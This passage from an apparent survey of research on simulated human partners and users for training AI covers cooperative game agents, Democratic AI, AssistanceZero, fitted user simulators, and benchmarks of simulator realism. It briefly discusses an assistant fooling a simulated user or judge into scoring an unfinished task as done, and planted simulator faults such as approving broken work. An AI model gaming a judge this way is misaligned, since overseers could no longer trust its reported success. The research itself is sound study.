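| Hybrid, using Astra's code | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

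Off-Belief Learning, an earlier method that avoids private conventions, cooperated fairly well with the human-trained bots but failed with the convention program. Written conventions greatly improved the coding agents' scores with that program, but evidently did not teach them how people in general play. With the human-trained bots, the conventions made little difference to Astra's score and lowered Fable's by about a point, which is within the margin of error.

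The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play but pays a charge for departing from the policy that the coding agent wrote:

$$L=L_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{imitation}},\qquad L_{\text{imitation}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\pi(a_{\text{code}}\mid\tau)\big]$$

Here a_code is the move that the written policy would make, and λ is 0.2. If the network gives that move a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.14, and at 1% it is 0.92. This method is close to the one used in Diplomacy, but it replaces the clone of human players with a program based on written rules. It produced the highest scores with both kinds of partner.

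None of these tests involved live people. The partners were other AI policies in Overcooked V2 and bots in Hanabi. The study also reports that policies written by Astra and Fable beat a human average of 5.7 in Yokai, a cooperative card game, but that average comes from 25 earlier games that people played with each other. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people.

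The coding agents didn't learn from recordings of people playing these games, but the language models behind them had trained on a vast amount of human writing, some of which probably described the games. When asked, both Claude models named all six Overcooked V2 layouts. Astra couldn't name any, and no model could reconstruct a layout exactly. The policies also cooperated well in two new kitchens the researchers designed, so memorised solutions can't explain all of their success.

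In Hanabi, the influence of human writing is easier to see. The models scored between 83% and 89% on a quiz about the H-group conventions. Even without the guide, policies by Astra and Fable scored 12.1 and 14.9 when paired with the convention program, while agents trained from scratch scored at most 5.6. The models had probably read about how people play, although a program written to be easy for strangers to understand might also happen to suit the conventions.

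Calling such a policy free of human data would therefore be misleading. Researchers do not have to record people at each new task, but the policy still draws on what people have written about cooking, card games and working together. Those texts can include conventions that an agent would be unlikely to discover through self-play, however many partners or kitchens it trained with.

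## Training assistants with simulated users

To train an assistant over whole conversations, developers combine both kinds of proxy. A user simulator writes the user's messages, and an AI judge or another scoring rule provides the reward. Errors in both can then affect what the assistant learns.

### Imitated players and their predicted votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) combined the two kinds of proxy to design a rule for sharing money. Their game has four players, one of whom receives ten coins each round while the other three each receive between two and ten. Players decide how many coins to pay into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and the rule determines how much each player gets back. Under an equal split, a player who pays in one coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so people gradually contribute less.

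The researchers trained a neural network on earlier games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. For the votes they used a formula, because pilot games had shown that people vote mostly by their payout relative to the coins they were given. Write ρ for a player's total payout divided by her coins per round. The chance that she votes for rule A over rule B is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4(\rho_A-\rho_B)}}$$

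This is the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1.4. A player with two coins a round who collects two more in total under A votes for A 80% of the time. A player with ten coins a round would need to collect ten more to be as likely to vote for A.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the sharing rule to win as many simulated votes as possible. New groups of people played under the trained rule and a rival, then voted on which to play again for money. The trained rule won 66.2% of votes against an equal split and 60.8% against a rule that returned each player's own contribution plus its 60% growth. It won 54.5% against a rule that paid players according to the share of their coins they contributed. Those two rules were about equally popular in the most unequal games, where the trained rule won 47.4%.

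To test whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way, but with simulated players who had learned to maximise their own earnings. People preferred the first rule 57.2% of the time. In unequal games, the second rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, leaving everyone with less. When all four received the same number of coins, people liked the two rules about equally. Imitating people therefore helped only where people behaved differently from players who maximise earnings.

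### A building assistant that has to infer the goal

People who ask for help usually know what they want better than they can say it. In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a game in Minecraft, where only the person can see the blueprint of the house to be built. Each correct step earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The assistant has to work out from the person's actions which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build.

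The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people, using 18 recorded building sessions by five volunteers. Two models had learned to build as fast as possible, and three were clones. The other three used piKL, a method that searches for good moves but favours those to which a clone gives a high probability. Meta trained similar agents for Diplomacy. The table compares four of the models with people building alone. The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's real actions, so lower is better.

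| Builder | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 95% | – |
| Trained for reward with PPO | 96% | 100% | 12.23 |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 97% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Clone | 17% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 44% | 91% | 1.98 |

The clone predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search brought its speed close to a person's and made its predictions only slightly worse.

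PPO, a standard learning algorithm, produced assistants that built almost nothing, because early guesses about a hidden plan mostly lose points. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead. With the piKL model as its partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

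Real people also found the assistant useful. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. However, Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with different simulated partners and tested only one of those assistants with people, so the study can't show how much less useful the assistant would have been if it had been trained with a worse model of the person.

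They also outline how to apply the idea to language models. One model plays a user with a task in mind, and the assistant sees only the messages. Another model, which knows the task, judges whether the conversation completed it. An assistant that convinced the simulated user it had succeeded when it hadn't would still get a low score, unless it also fooled the judge.

### Changing only the simulated user

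Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in almost this way and measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They took the users' goals from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training looks for the assistant π_θ with the highest expected score,

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[r(z,u_1,a_1,\ldots,u_n,a_n)\big],\qquad u_t\sim\pi_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid z,u_1,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

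where z is the user's goal, the u's are the simulated user's messages and the a's are the assistant's replies. The conversation has at most five messages from the user. Two language models then read it, together with the goal, and each gives it a mark from 0 to 10. Their average is the reward r. The assistant never sees z.

The starting assistant (Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model), the judges and the learning algorithm were the same every time. Only π_sim changed. Suh and colleagues built four simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model:

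- The first followed an instruction to play a user with a given goal. This is the most common kind because it needs no human data.
- The second did the same but opened with a real user's first message.
- The third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user.
- The fourth, the *fitted* simulator, had trained on the messages that real users wrote in WildChat.

The researchers first tested the trained assistants on WildBench, which supplies real conversations up to the last reply and a checklist for judging that reply. AI judges, different from those used in training, decided which assistant's reply met more checklist items. People then compared some of the assistants directly.

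| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Wins over untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play, persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fitted to real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

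For the human test, the researchers randomly assigned each of 283 people a type of writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic from a list and talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with plain role-play did no better than the untrained one (the 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the untrained one and won 57.3% of its comparisons with the assistant trained with role-play. People often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long.

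WildBench somewhat favours the fitted simulator because the benchmark and the simulator's training data come from the same collection, although the conversations don't overlap. The study with people doesn't have this problem, but it included only the plainest role-play simulator, so the gap between 50.6% and 58.1% doesn't show how people would judge an assistant trained with personas. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator still beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time.

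### Trained with one simulator, tested with another

Suh and colleagues explain the failure of role-play by treating the user as part of the environment. A role-playing model writes clear, cooperative and predictable messages, so the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations in training. To test this, they paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The last simulator in the table was trained on later WildChat conversations, which involved different chatbots, and was not used to train any assistant. The figures are scores out of 100 from the judges used in training.

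| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-play | With real first message | With persona | With fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

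When tested with the plain role-play simulator, the assistant trained with that simulator does almost as well as the one trained with the fitted simulator. The gap widens to about five points when they are tested with the other two role-playing simulators and to nearly ten with the fitted ones. The assistant trained with real first messages also falls further behind as conversations with the fitted simulator get longer. A developer who tested an assistant only with the role-playing model used to train it would not see these larger gaps.

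The assistants rank in the same order in the table as they did with people, which supports using unfamiliar simulators as an inexpensive test. The size of the gains is less trustworthy. The role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points more than the untrained one even with the fitted simulators, while people had no detectable preference between the two. The tasks differed from those in training, but the same judges had supplied the training reward, so some of those 12 points may reflect the judges' biases.

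A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from people. Fitted simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that beat the untrained one 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, with nearly all of the gain coming between 14 and 32 billion. For role-play with personas, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave 61.3%, while newer models with 14 and 32 billion gave 60.0% and 63.3%, differences that could be chance. Stronger models may not have helped here because they can write more fluently without writing more like a user.

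It remains unclear whether the fitted simulator works because it resembles people or because it is varied and difficult. The same question arose for cooking partners, where agents trained with enough variety cooperated well with people they had no data on. Personas add variety without further human data, and they helped. Testing the two explanations would require a simulator as varied as the fitted one but unlike real users, which Suh and colleagues did not include.

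The study also tested only assistants with at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. On WildBench, the benefit was largest in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items than the role-play-trained assistant did. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The simulator learned from people's conversations with OpenAI models of 2023 and 2024, and as training changes the assistant, its replies may become unlike any that those people answered. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant trains, or starting short simulated exchanges from points in real conversations.

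### How simulated customers differ from people

Developers also test assistants with simulated users. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a simulated customer follows a written script for a task such as returning an order, and an AI agent must help within the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave the same 165 scripts to 451 people and 31 simulators, and had them all talk to the same agent.

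Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each out of 100. Four compare behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, how she seeks or expresses clarity, and how she reacts when things go wrong. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100$$

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. Short messages made up 1.0% of those by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 29.0% of people's, which scores only 6.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which scores 47.6. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversation match people's.

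The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and rarely complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Describing real customers' habits in the prompt made one simulator behave more like people in some ways, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

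The simulators' ratings were also wrong. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's check, people considered 70.6% successful, so the check was no substitute for their opinions. A training run that used either the simulators' ratings or the check as its reward would inherit these errors.

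People's figures also depend on who the people are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks. They had first run each task five times with a simulated customer and chosen three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. Their calibration error is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|$$

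where s_i is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty i and w_i is the share of human conversations at that difficulty. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. These two errors, of 30.8 and 21.0 points, would partly cancel in an overall success rate, but the formula adds them up.

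The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group that the researchers recruited in every country.

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages in the United States, the calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. The gap in success was widest among people over 55, though only 22 participants that age spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

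Some calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. Seshadri and colleagues classed a task as hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. But they used the same tasks and simulated results for every group, so bad luck can't easily explain why the error was nearly twice as large for one dialect as for the other. An assistant trained with such a simulator might learn to serve some people better than others, though the researchers tested only existing agents.

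They also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. With people, the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of failures, often through a misunderstanding or by doing only part of the task. With simulated customers, that figure was 40.0%, and the agent was more often to blame.

### A simulator built for training

Most simulators are ordinary assistants, trained to be helpful, that are asked to play a user. In *MIMESIS*, published in October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta built a simulator specifically for the role. They first trained a language model on human conversations to predict the user's next message. They then trained it on a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so that it learned to write such thoughts privately before each message.

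The third stage was reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks, including acting out 13 kinds of difficult behaviour that the researchers found in the same dataset. For example, a user may judge answers by a standard she never mentions, keep changing her requirements, or refuse to answer a clarifying question. The simulator earned reward for showing the behaviour at a natural point and staying consistent with the facts of the case, and lost points for describing the behaviour instead of acting it out.

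Phan and colleagues then froze MIMESIS, which has 9 billion parameters, and used it as the simulated user to train an agent in multi-turn tasks. They trained a second agent the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents with nine other simulators, none of which had been used in training. Averaged over eight kinds of task, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with every simulator, and its overall mean was 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the other agent. It scored higher even with GPT-5.6 as the user, although training with GPT-5.5 might have given the other agent an advantage there.

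The simulator's private thoughts can also serve as feedback. After each exchange, a coaching model reads the thought and the user's next message and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. The training software then checks how the note changes the probability of each token in the agent's actual reply. Each token gets the weight

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the log-probability of the token with the note minus its log-probability without it, and β is a setting. With β at 1, a token that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.67, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.33. Training raises the probability of tokens in proportion to these weights, in addition to the usual reward. This increased the mean score to 31.09. The finished agent works without the notes.

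All nine test users were simulators. The gain is broad enough to rule out an agent that has only learned the habits of one simulator, but it doesn't show that people would notice the improvement. In Suh's study, people had no preference between the untrained assistant and a trained one that did much better with every simulator.

Phan and colleagues do use human data to show that ordinary models simulate users poorly. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on τ-bench 63.6% of the time with real people and over 82% of the time with three leading models as customers. Zhou's team measured the same 63.6% with real people and an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker GPT-5.2.

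### Realism, obedience and benefit

Researchers disagree about what makes a simulator good, and the answer affects which one a developer should use.

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Simulated users' behaviour with real users' | Whether an assistant learns anything useful from it |
| Obedience | The simulator's behaviour with its written instructions | Real people's mistakes and refusals |
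| Benefit | Assistants trained with different simulators, as people judge them | Why one simulator worked better, and whether it would on other tasks |

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure only how realistic simulated users are, regardless of whether the task succeeds. It compares the variety of words used by simulators and real users, and it uses AI judges to rate how human the simulators' messages sound. Some simulators that the judges found convincing did not match real users' range of words, and the ratings changed with the choice of judge.

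*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether simulated users obey their instructions. It has several checks for each of 375 customer-service tasks, and a simulator passes a conversation only if it meets all of them. The paper compares seven simulators with the same agent. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. These violations hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. An agent trained with such a simulator would earn the full reward without practising how to find information.

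A simulator can obey its script without being realistic. Many of the human failures that Seshadri and colleagues recorded happened because people misunderstood the script or followed only part of it. Reproducing those mistakes would lower a simulator's score for obedience, but without them the agent would get no practice in dealing with them.

A simulator's measured realism can also be a poor guide to how well it trains an assistant. Suh and colleagues modelled their fitted simulator on UserLM, an earlier model also trained on WildChat users' messages. In Zhou's customer-service test, UserLM scored 62.0 on the index, well below GPT-5.1's 73.5, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The two results don't contradict each other, because UserLM was smaller than Suh's model and following a detailed script is a different task from chatting about one's own request. Still,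 a developer choosing by that index would have rejected the kind of simulator that produced the better assistant.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores detect obvious faults. They planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of them. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, applied here to tasks it was not designed for, detected none. Averages over many simulated users can look right even if individual ones pursue the wrong goal. One fault, cutting conversations short, improved some realism scores because the original simulator wrote more messages on average than real users did.

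Their own measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed the measures with these faults in mind. They then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people and agents built things like apps and games. MIMESIS scored lowest, with 51 out of 100, and the best simulator scored 70. The comparison was uneven because MIMESIS received only a goal and the agent's text, while the researchers' simulators had a detailed profile of each user. The test measured how well simulators rank agents and resemble real users, but no one trained an agent with them.

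Benefit is the most direct measure for training, but measuring it is slow and expensive. Suh and colleagues needed 283 people to compare three assistants on one kind of task. Jain and Sandhu propose a small experiment that trains agents with more and less obedient simulators to find out whether obedience predicts benefit. For testing, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.
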